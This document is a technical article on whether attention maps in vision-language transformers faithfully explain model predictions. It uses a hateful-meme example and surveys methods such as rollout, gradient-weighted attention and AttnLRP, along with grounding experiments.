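# Attention weights as explanations in multimodal transformers

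## What attention weights are and what an explanation must show

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one position in a neural network's input draws on another. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language systems, compute these weights in every layer. When the input combines a picture with text, some of the weights connect a word to a part of the picture, and researchers can lay them over the picture as a heat map. Making this attention map takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the weights. The map also seems to show what a prediction was based on, which people often ask about these models.

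*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and suggested that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", illustrating this with attention patterns from its own models. *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022) used attention maps to examine whether hateful-meme classifiers linked slurs to people in the picture, and used gradients rather than attention weights to estimate how much the image contributed. Whether attention maps can support such conclusions depends on how the weights enter the computation and on what an explanation has to show.

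### The attention computation

A transformer represents every position in its input (a word, say) as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Attention updates each vector by mixing in information from the others. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the operation as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices with one row per position. The model computes them by multiplying the position vectors by three learned matrices, so every position gets a query (its row in $Q$), a key (its row in $K$) and a value (its row in $V$). The product $QK^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, a score for how well the two fit. The number $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax then turns each row of scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into positive weights $e^{s_j}/\sum_i e^{s_i}$ that sum to 1. These are the attention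 weights, and multiplying them by $V$ gives each position a weighted average of the value vectors.

The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d}$ to aid training. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so vectors with more components tend to produce scores that are larger in magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a range where its gradients nearly vanish, which would slow learning.

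Take a picture of a skunk on a lawn with the text "love the way you smell today". Suppose that in one part of the model $d=4$, that the word "smell" has the query $(1,2,0,1)$, and that an object detector has found two regions: the skunk, with key $(2,1,0,0)$, and the grass, with key $(0,1,3,0)$. The dot products are 4 for the skunk and 2 for the grass. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}=2$ gives scores of 2 and 1. Since $e^2\approx 7.39$ and $e^1\approx 2.72$, the weights come to $7.39/10.11\approx 0.73$ for the skunk and $0.27$ for the grass. If the skunk's value is $(1,0)$ and the grass's value is $(0,2)$, the word "smell" receives

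$$0.73\,(1,0)+0.27\,(0,2)=(0.73,\ 0.54).$$

The attention map for "smell" would show a bright skunk and a dim lawn.

The weights are shares of a fixed total. If the word "today" were added alongside the two regions and had a score of 2, the skunk's weight would fall from 0.73 to 0.42, although nothing about the skunk or the word "smell" had changed.

A transformer layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The layer joins their outputs end to end, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, adds the original vector, and passes each position through a small feed-forward network. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads therefore produces 144 sets of attention weights for every input, so a single attention map shows either one of these sets or an average of several.

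### From words and regions to a prediction

VisualBERT and ViLBERT, both from 2019, are vision-language transformers, which encode words and image regions together and feed a classifier. They build on BERT, a text encoder in which every word can attend to every other. They also rely on a separate object detector, which proposes boxes in the image and describes each box by a vector called a region feature. An attention map over regions can therefore highlight only boxes that the detector proposed.

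*VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that takes words and image-region features in one sequence. Each region's input vector is the sum of its visual feature and an embedding that marks it as part of an image, plus a position embedding where the data already align words with boxes. The sequence passes through 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Any word can attend to any region or any other word, and regions can attend to words. Li and colleagues first trained the model on about 100,000 captioned photographs to predict hidden words using the picture and to tell fitting captions from random ones. For question answering, they then put a mask token after the question and fed only that token's final vector to an output layer that chose the answer.

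ViLBERT (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) has separate streams for text and image regions. Lu and colleagues argued that the two need different amounts of processing, because region features already come out of a deep network while words start out raw. The streams meet in co-attention layers, where each passes its keys and values to the other. The text stream computes $\mathrm{Attention}(Q_{\text{text}},K_{\text{image}},V_{\text{image}})$, and the image stream does the reverse. Finally, the model multiplies element by element the final vectors of two special tokens, one for the whole image and one for the whole text, and passes the product to a classifier.

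The meaning of a given weight depends on the design. In ViLBERT's co-attention layers, a word can attend only to image positions, so its weights on the image always sum to 1, even if the image isn't useful for that word. In VisualBERT, a word attends to both image regions and words, and its weights on all of them together sum to 1. A weight of 0.3 on the skunk could therefore be unremarkable in ViLBERT and unusually high in VisualBERT.

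Whether an attention weight can affect the prediction also depends on which final vectors the classifier uses. Suppose it uses only the final vector of a single token, as in Li and colleagues' question-answering setup. In the last layer, the weight from "smell" to the skunk cannot affect the prediction, because it changes only the final vector of "smell", which the classifier doesn't use. In earlier layers, the same link can matter, but only if a later layer carries the result from "smell" to the token whose vector the classifier uses.

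Later vision-language models (VLMs) mostly drop both the object detector and the classifier. In LLaVA (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), a vision encoder turns the image into a grid of patch features. A learned matrix then projects each feature into the space of the language model's word vectors, and the resulting visual tokens enter the language model alongside the words of the instruction. There are more visual tokens than there were region features. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives 576 for a single 336-pixel view. Designs also differ in where image features enter the language model. Qwen3-VL compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token and also adds features from three levels of its vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). These models write their answers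 one token at a time, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. When the image precedes the question, the visual tokens inside the language model therefore cannot draw on the question. Each answer token also has its own attention weights, so anyone making an attention map must choose which answer tokens to use.

### The Hateful Memes dataset

A task that requires both the picture and the text is a good test case for these maps. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a task with a Facebook AI dataset of 10,000 memes, each labelled hateful or not hateful. A meme counts as hateful if it directly or indirectly attacks people based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability.

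The dataset began with more than a million images posted in public social media groups, which were cut down to 162,000 distinct memes. Annotators then discarded violating content, including every meme that contained a slur, because a slur can be enough to identify a meme as hateful from its text alone. A search for slurs in this dataset, like the one by Hee and colleagues, will therefore find mostly ordinary words used in a derogatory way. Annotators rebuilt the remaining memes on licensed stock photographs, and others rated them for hatefulness. A new group of annotators later agreed with the final test labels 84.7% of the time, so a fair number of the labels are debatable.

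The dataset stands out for its benign confounders. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for the smallest replacement of the image, or of the text, that would make the meme harmless. Kiela and colleagues give the example of a meme that is mean rather than hateful, the skunk with "love the way you smell today". Replacing the skunk with roses turns the sentence into a compliment, while changing the text to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes the meme a statement about skunks. The original shares its text with the first variant and its image with the second, so a classifier needs both text and image to distinguish it from the two variants.

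In the development and test sets, which hold 5% and 10% of the data, the mix is fixed:

| Type of meme | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal hate (confounders exist for both image and text) | 40% | hateful |
| Unimodal hate (the image or the text is hateful alone) | 10% | hateful |
| Benign text confounder | 20% | not hateful |
| Benign image confounder | 20% | not hateful |
| Random harmless meme | 10% | not hateful |

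Confounders are more useful than ordinary test items for studying explanations. If a model gives different outputs for the skunk meme and the roses meme, the difference must come from the image, because the text is the same. The comparison establishes this without an attention map, but it doesn't show which part of the image caused the difference.

The confounders have a weakness, though. Das, Wahi and Li (2020), in *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes*, noticed that most of the hateful memes had been made harmless with text that simply describes the picture. A classifier could therefore often be right by checking whether the text reads like a caption of the image. It would need both image and text for this, but it would not have to recognise an insult. Das and colleagues used this pattern themselves by adding automatically generated captions to their classifier's input.

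### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good, which the literature has often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An attention map only scores parts of the input, so it is faithful if those scores reflect what the output depended on.

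A map that highlights the skunk is plausible, because a person asked to justify the verdict would also point to the skunk, but it may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real grounds. The judge would have been more wary of an unconvincing explanation.

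Asking people whether a map looks right cannot establish faithfulness, because they don't already know how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out comparison with correct answers supplied by humans, since an explanation should work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. If a map helps its users perform better, that is still weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. They don't exempt attention for being part of the model, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other.

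Jacovi and Goldberg read a heat map as a set of claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others. One can test these claims by erasing the parts with the highest scores to see whether the decision changes, or those with the lowest scores to see whether it stays the same. Such heat maps rest on what they call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They take this assumption from the literature without necessarily endorsing it. The Hateful Memes dataset was designed to violate it. In one example, a picture of a skunk and a sentence containing the word "smell" are each harmless alone but mean together. A heat map that gives the skunk one score and "smell" another cannot show that the effect comes from their combination.

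Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information, and the two will always differ on some inputs. Every method therefore fails a strict standard, which makes the verdict "not faithful" uninformative, and they call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose instead to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, and whether that is enough for the use at hand. The proposal is sensible, but someone now has to decide how much is enough. A map that misleads one time in five is good enough for a developer hunting for bugs, but presumably not for the judge. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the formal criteria to future work.

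### Four claims behind one map

Someone who publishes the map with the bright skunk may have any of four claims in mind.

1. The model has matched the word "smell" to the skunk.
2. Information moved from the skunk region to the word "smell".
3. The model's output depended on the skunk region.
4. The model's output is right.

The claims call for different evidence. To check the match, we compare the weights with people's annotations of which word refers to which region (the literature calls matching words to regions "grounding"). To check that information moved, we have to look at the value vectors as well as the weights, since the formula multiplies the two. To test dependence, we change or remove the skunk and see whether the output changes. We can check whether the output is right by comparing it with the label, without looking inside the model.

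None of the four guarantees the next. An attention head may match "smell" to the skunk while the values it passes along are close to zero. Information may reach "smell" and stop there, as with the last-layer weights that the classifier never receives. A model may also depend on the skunk and still be wrong, for instance if it has learned to treat every skunk as an insult and flags "skunks have a very particular smell".

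The output can also depend on the skunk when the attention map for "smell" gives it little weight, because the region's information reached the classifier through another word or through the token that stands for the whole text. Current models sometimes answer correctly without depending on the right region at all. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) asked a VLM "Is there a tennis racket?" about a photograph. They deleted the image content in order of importance, starting with the box a human annotator had drawn around the racket, and the model's confidence hardly changed. An attention map centred on the racket would have been plausible and the answer would have been correct, but the answer did not depend on the racket in the picture.

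Faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, concerns the third claim. Plausibility depends mostly on the first, since people find a map convincing when it highlights the region they would have picked themselves. Much of the disagreement over attention maps arises because authors or readers treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for the third.

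## What a single attention weight leaves out

An attention weight belongs to one head in one layer. The whole network, including the vector that the weight multiplies, the other layers and the classifier, determines whether the output depended on the skunk region. Several methods account for these other parts, but each covers only some of them.

### The length of the value vector

Each attention weight multiplies a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector adds little to the head's output. Suppose a head gives two positions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. The first position contributes a vector of length $0.8\times 0.1=0.08$, and the second contributes one of length $0.2\times 2=0.4$. An attention map would show the first position four times as bright as the second, although the second contributes five times as much.

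Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output for position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

"Attention is Not Only a Weight" (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposed measuring $\lVert\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, the length of the weighted vector, instead of the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is its value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix.

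They then checked how much the lengths $\lVert f(x)\rVert$ vary in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation was on average 22% of the mean. In the head with the widest relative spread, the lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66. A factor of 20, as in the example, is therefore extreme, and for most words the weight is probably a fair guide to the size of the contribution. But common words tended to have shorter vectors (the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75), while the attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). The shorter vectors reduce the contribution of words like "the" in a way that an attention map doesn't show.

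Contribution lengths also helped in a German-to-English translation model, where Kobayashi and colleagues matched words in the two languages by picking the strongest link. The error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with contribution lengths. This is evidence about word matching and doesn't show what the translation depended on.

Measuring only the length of a contribution discards its direction. Two contributions of length 0.4 add up to a length of 0.8 if they point in the same direction and cancel out if they point in opposite directions. Kobayashi and colleagues partly address this by adding up a position's contributions from all heads in a layer before measuring the length, but contributions from different positions can still cancel.

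### Different weights, same output

Two different attention maps can produce the same output. Suppose the value vectors have a single component and three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights $(0.2,\,0.6,\,0.2)$ give $0.6+0.4=1$, and the weights $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ give $0.2+0.8=1$. The middle position gets the most weight in the first map and the least in the second, but everything computed from the head's output is the same.

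*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) showed that, for long inputs, different attention weights can normally produce the same output. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(x_j)$, so that the head's output is $AT$, where $A$ holds the weights. If the input has $n$ positions and the head's value vectors have $d_v$ components, $T$ has rank at most $d_v$. When $n$ is larger than $d_v$, a row of weights can therefore change in at least $n-d_v$ independent directions without changing the output. Keeping the sum of the weights at 1 removes at most one direction, which leaves at least $n-d_v-1$. Softmax weights are always positive, and a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive. BERT's heads have $d_v=64$, so a passage of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 directions. A VLM with 576 visual tokens would also have $n$ larger than $d_v$,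 unless its heads were about nine times as wide as BERT's.

To deal with this, Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts from each row of weights the component that has no influence on the output:

$$A^{\perp}=A-\mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}\,A$$

$\mathrm{LN}(T)$ is the set of all rows that $T$ maps to zero. The effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1.

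*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how a model computes its weights. A head computes them from queries and keys of limited size, so it may be unable to produce the alternative weights that the proof allows. This weakens the claim that the model could just as well have had a different attention map. But it doesn't make the map a reliable explanation, because the weights the model did compute still contain a component that has no effect on the output.

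### What a position holds after several layers

Attention maps are usually labeled with the words and regions of the input. These labels are accurate in the first layer, but the weights in the eighth layer connect vectors in which the previous seven layers have already mixed information from different words and regions.

Brunner and colleagues estimated how much mixing occurs in BERT. For 408 inputs, they calculated how strongly the vector at each position responds to small changes in each input token, and expressed each response as a share of the position's total. After the first layer, a position's own token had a median share of 30.6%. This fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, 30% of positions responded more to some other token than to their own.

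Brunner and colleagues could nevertheless recover 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors, using a learned linear transformation and a search for the nearest token in the same input. The two findings are compatible because a vector can be matched to the right token out of about 58 (the average input length) without being made up mostly of that token. In an attention map, the label "skunk" therefore probably still identifies the position, but much of the information there may come from elsewhere. These figures are for text, and image regions might mix differently.

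Attention is also not the only thing that changes a position's vector. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, write a layer in two steps:

$$\hat{x}_i=x_i+\sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x)_i,\qquad x_i'=\hat{x}_i+\mathrm{FFN}(\hat{x}_i)$$

An attention map doesn't show the effects of the residual connection or the feed-forward network (FFN). The residual connection carries the old vector $x_i$ through the first step unchanged. If $x_i$ has length 10 and the heads together add a vector of length 0.5, even a drastic change in the attention weights would change the result only a little. The FFN in the second step can't bring in information from other positions, but it can amplify or cancel what attention has brought in.

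### For or against

Softmax returns only positive numbers, so an attention weight doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the model's score. Suppose a picture shows a skunk and a bunch of roses, and a head in the last layer gives each a weight of 0.5 when it updates the token that the classifier uses. The skunk's value vector is $(2,0)$ and the roses' is $(0,3)$. The classifier computes its score for "mean" by subtracting the second component from the first. If we leave aside the residual connection and the feed-forward network, the skunk raises the score by $0.5\times 2=1$ and the roses lower it by $0.5\times 3=1.5$.

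The skunk and the roses are equally bright on the attention map, and the contribution lengths of 1 and 1.5 don't show that the two contributions oppose each other either. In a hateful-meme classifier, the brightest region could be the one that made the meme look harmless. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a method for explaining a VLM's answers without access to its internals, argues more generally that a weight measures how much the model read from a position, but nothing ties that number to the final answer.

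### Attention sinks

Some positions, known as attention sinks, receive a lot of attention in nearly every input even though they carry little that the output needs. BERT's best-known sink is the separator token, which marks the end of each piece of text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the attention weights for 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The separator occurs twice in each passage, so it would get about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly, but in layers 6 to 10 it got more than half.

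Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator as a "no-op" when its function doesn't apply. A head's weights have to sum to 1, so they must go somewhere. For example, in a head that links direct objects to their verbs, most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator. The gradients support this reading, since from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators had very little effect on BERT's predictions of hidden words. Clark and colleagues also considered whether the separators might collect a summary of the passage for other positions to use. If so, the separators should attend to the whole passage, but over 90% of their attention went to separators.

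A separator can receive a lot of attention yet contribute little to the output, because the more attention it receives, the shorter its value vector tends to be. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the attention weight on a separator and the length of its value vector, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, cautions against the simple remedy of leaving special tokens out of the map, because their functions are not yet well understood and attention to them may matter to the model. Leaving them out can also exaggerate the remaining weights. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the separator and 0.06 on the skunk, a map without the separator, rescaled to its brightest remaining spot, will show the skunk at full brightness. The meme classifiers ViLBERT and VisualBERT also use separator tokens, so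 the same cautions apply to their maps.

Visual tokens can be sinks too. Kang and colleagues noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended strongly to the same few visual tokens whether the word was "knife" or "cup". The vectors of these tokens have extreme values in the same few fixed components as the vector of the beginning-of-text token, a well-known sink in language models. Kang and colleagues therefore call a token a sink if the largest absolute value among these components is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. In one set of photographs, 90.5% of the visual sinks lay in the background, but 82.9% of all visual tokens did too, so location alone is a poor way to recognise sinks.

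The researchers tested whether LLaVA needed the visual sinks, the brightest spots on the attention map, by preventing text tokens from attending to them. Performance hardly changed, but it dropped markedly when they blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens. The visual sinks' contributions, measured by vector length, were also much smaller than those of other visual tokens.

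Models do have some use for attention to sinks. Kang and colleagues also moved 60% of the attention on sinks, including those in the text, to other visual tokens. Benchmark scores rose slightly when they did this only in heads that already attended mostly to image content. When they did it in all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scores fell to zero. The "no-op" idea plausibly explains this. A head with nothing to add can leave its attention on a sink with a short value vector, and moving that attention elsewhere makes the head add something. In the blocking experiment, by contrast, heads could still attend to the sinks in the text.

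More recent VLMs also give extra attention to parts of the image for reasons that seem to have little to do with the question. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) tested four of them, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and all four gave disproportionate attention to the image border. Their enrichment factor for the border was between 1.18 and 1.50, compared with 0.53 for the boxes that people had drawn around relevant regions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the factor for the top left corner was 6.64. Whether or not all of these positions are sinks, high attention to a corner is weak evidence that the answer came from there.

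### Attention rollout

Attention rollout deals with the mixing across layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start by averaging the weights over all heads in layer $\ell$, which gives a matrix $W_\ell$. They then add the residual connection as an identity matrix $I$, in which each position attends only to itself, and multiply the layers together:

$$A_\ell=\tfrac{1}{2}W_\ell+\tfrac{1}{2}I,\qquad \tilde{A}_\ell=A_\ell\,\tilde{A}_{\ell-1},\qquad \tilde{A}_1=A_1$$

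The entry of $\tilde{A}_\ell$ in row $i$ and column $j$ estimates how much of input $j$ has reached position $i$ after $\ell$ layers. It is the sum of the strengths of all paths from $j$ to $i$, where the strength of a path is the product of the weights along it.

In the first layer of a two-layer model, "smell" might give the skunk a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while the classifier's token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the classifier's token might give "smell" a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4. That token gives the skunk zero weight in both layers, so neither layer's map for it shows the skunk. With the residual connections, the link from the classifier's token to "smell" becomes 0.3 and the link from "smell" to the skunk becomes 0.4. Rollout therefore gives the skunk $0.3\times 0.4=0.12$, "smell" $0.3\times 0.6=0.18$, and the classifier's token the remaining 0.70.

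Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from a position back to each input. A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows, so the path through "smell" could carry 0.3 rather than 0.12. But the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and *AtMan* (2023) found that it required too much computation for large language models.

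Rollout represents the residual connection by assuming that it always supplies half of the new vector. It leaves out the feed-forward networks and the value vectors. A sink with a large weight and a short value vector therefore keeps its large share, and the multiplication carries that share into later layers. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the method rests on many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise uses words such as "influence" only for the propagation that rollout defines, not for the exact changes in the model's internal vectors.

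Rollout is also not specific to any output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it estimates what reached the classifier's token regardless of which class scores highest. For a given meme, rollout would produce the same map to explain "hateful" as to explain "not hateful".

Rollout has a further problem in VLMs that generate text, where early tokens collect more attention simply because no position can attend to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema, who had tested rollout only on encoders, recommended correcting for this before applying rollout. *AtMan* applied rollout to a generative model and found large artefacts on the last two image patches, which it tentatively attributed to the same restriction on attention.

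### Gradient-weighted attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, developed a method for models that combine two kinds of input. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. As Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, explain, this gives weights that take the prediction into account, where rollout merely averages over the heads. In symbols,

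$$\bar{A}=\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\right],\qquad \nabla A=\frac{\partial z}{\partial A}$$

where $z$ is the output score to be explained, such as the one for "hateful". The sign $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry, the superscript $+$ sets negative numbers to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads.

In the example with the skunk and the roses, raising the weight on the skunk slightly raises the score for "mean" by twice as much, because the skunk's value vector is $(2,0)$. The gradient is therefore 2 for the skunk and −3 for the roses. Multiplying each gradient by its weight of 0.5 gives 1 and −1.5, which are exactly the two contributions to the score. In this simple case, the gradient recovers both the length and the direction of the value vector. It also reduces the importance assigned to attention sinks, because the output barely changes when their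 weights do.

The method then carries these weights through the layers. For a single-sequence model like VisualBERT, it starts with $R=I$, since each position at first contains only its own input, and updates

$$R\leftarrow R+\bar{A}R$$

at every layer. The row for the classifier's token then contains the relevance of each word and region. For ViLBERT's two streams, the method keeps separate matrices for the relevance of words to words, regions to regions, and each to the other. When words attend to regions, the matrix that relates words to regions grows by

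$$R_{\text{text,image}}\leftarrow R_{\text{text,image}}+R_{\text{text,text}}^{\top}\,\bar{A}\,R_{\text{image,image}}$$

apart from a normalisation of the two outer matrices. They trace both ends of the link back to the original words and regions, because by then the vectors at both ends are mixtures.

Setting negative numbers to zero removes much of the information about sign. The roses' −1.5 becomes 0, so on the map they look as if the model had ignored them. A reader would need a second map, for the opposite score, to see that they counted against "mean". The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. If a picture shows two skunks and either one is enough for the verdict, changing the attention to one of them may have almost no effect, so both could get low relevance.

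Feed-forward networks influence the result only through the gradient, which passes back through the later layers. Huang and colleagues criticise the update for how it treats the residual connection, because it adds the old and new relevance with equal weight regardless of how much each matters to the output. They replace it with $R\leftarrow\alpha R+\beta\bar{A}R$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ sum to 1 and depend on the vectors before and after attention, multiplied by their gradients.

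### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method originally designed to find the contributions of single pixels to image classifications. LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the components of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used LRP to find the important heads in translation models, describes its principle as keeping the total constant from layer to layer:

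$$\sum_d R^{(\ell)}_d=\sum_d R^{(\ell+1)}_d=z$$

When a number in the network is a sum of parts $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and has relevance $R$, the basic rule gives each part the relevance

$$R_i=\frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k+\varepsilon}\,R$$

where the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the example, the score is $1-1.5=-0.5$. Dividing it by this rule, and ignoring $\varepsilon$, returns $+1$ for the skunk and $-1.5$ for the roses. The signs survive, and the parts add up to the score.

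A transformer also contains steps that aren't sums, so LRP needs further rules for them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions for transformers applied their rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward networks. For the activation functions in those networks, which transform one number at a time, LRP can simply pass the relevance on unchanged. Attention and normalisation have rules of their own. According to *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), the efficient form of AttnLRP comes down to

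$$R(x)=x\odot\widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

where $x$ is the input and $\widetilde{\nabla}$ is a gradient computed with these modified rules. A single backward pass is enough.

AttnLRP thus accounts for the value vectors, the mixing across layers, the residual connections and the feed-forward networks, and it keeps the sign of each contribution. A sink receives high relevance only if the output depends on it under AttnLRP's rules, whatever its attention weight. Because the method attributes the output through the whole model, including the attention computation, its result is no longer an attention map. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers still leaves out the relevance that belongs to a token's position.

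A rule can keep the total constant and still divide it wrongly. Suppose the score is the product of two numbers, one for the skunk and one for "smell", both equal to 1. The score is then 1, and a rule that splits the credit evenly gives each of them 0.5. Removing the skunk would reduce the score to zero, though its credit of 0.5 might suggest that the score would drop only by half.

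## What attention heads in vision-language transformers line up

Much of what an attention weight leaves out, such as the length of the value vector and what later layers do with it, is irrelevant to whether a model has matched a word to a region. If a head puts most of the weight from "smell" on the skunk, it has picked out the skunk. Researchers can check such matches directly against datasets in which people have drawn a box around the thing each phrase refers to. Attention maps match these boxes surprisingly well if one picks the right heads.

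### Matching phrases to boxes in VisualBERT

Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2020), in *What Does BERT with Vision Look At?*, treated each of VisualBERT's 144 heads as a ready-made classifier. They tested the heads on Flickr30K Entities, a set of captioned photographs in which annotators linked caption phrases to boxes in the images. For each linked phrase, they took the image region that received the most attention as the head's prediction, and counted it as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box was at least 0.5. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two identical boxes offset sideways by a third of their width have an IoU of 0.5.

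VisualBERT's best attention head matched phrases to the correct box 50.77% of the time, though the model's training had included no labels for which phrase belonged to which box. A baseline that always chose the box with the highest detection confidence was right 17.33% of the time. When Li and colleagues trained the model on the matching task itself, with an extra attention block, it reached 70.4% on the development set, where the detector's boxes allowed at most 87.0%.

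Accuracy peaked in the higher layers. One caption describes a woman in a white sweater whose husband is teasing her. In the lower layers, "woman" and "husband" both put a lot of attention on the woman, but by the final layers each word attended to the right person.

The score excludes attention to other words, so a head can count as correct even if it puts only 10% of its attention on the image. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish in their plots the heads that put, on average, more than 20% of an entity's attention on image regions.

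Words that don't name anything in the picture can also attend to a fitting region, as when "wearing" attends to the man in the shirt. For each common grammatical relation, Li and colleagues found at least one head that clearly beat the baseline at finding the region of the related word. The best head for number words scored 67.4%, against 23.2% for the baseline. But the best head for punctuation scored 48.8%, against 23.3%, even though a comma doesn't refer to anything. Perhaps the comma's vector already contained information from neighbouring words, or perhaps the head attends to the most prominent person from many positions. Beating the baseline doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the baseline doesn't use the text. A head that didn't use the text either could still beat it by better predicting what captions usually mention.

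### Linked and random pairs

A better control is to keep the region and change the phrase. Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) did this in *Behind the Scene* for two models, UNITER and LXMERT. UNITER processes words and regions in one sequence, like VisualBERT, while LXMERT has separate streams, like ViLBERT. They measured the attention weight between each region and the phrase that Flickr30K's annotators had linked to it, then between the region and a random phrase. For the opposite direction, they compared the linked region with a random one. The table gives the average weight in whichever head had the highest average.

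| Model and direction | Type of object | Linked pair | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER, region to phrase | animals | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| UNITER, region to phrase | people | 0.165 | 0.106 |
| UNITER, phrase to region | animals | 0.137 | 0.047 |
| UNITER, phrase to region | people | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| UNITER, phrase to region | clothing | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| LXMERT, region to phrase | people | 0.145 | 0.056 |
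| LXMERT, phrase to region | people | 0.063 | 0.057 |

Linked regions and phrases mostly got more attention than random pairs, so the heads respond to the particular phrase. The effect is clearest in attention from regions to phrases. In the opposite direction, which an attention map for a word shows, the differences were small in absolute terms and sometimes absent. Some of the attention is unrelated to the link. When the pairs referred to people, the same UNITER head (the twelfth in layer 9) had the highest weight from regions to both linked and random phrases, so it seems to attend to text in general as well.

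In a stricter comparison in an appendix, Cao and colleagues checked how often the head they had selected for a type of object gave the linked pair more weight than all the other pairs. It did so in 59% of cases for instruments and 53% for animals, but only 33% for people and 23% for body parts.

They also looked for heads in which image regions attend to words. A head qualified on a given input if at least one region put more than half of its attention on words, which is a lenient test because each image has several dozen regions. Only 15% of UNITER's heads qualified on more than half of the inputs, while one qualified on 92%. Training apparently gave a few heads this role, since nothing in a single-sequence model requires it.

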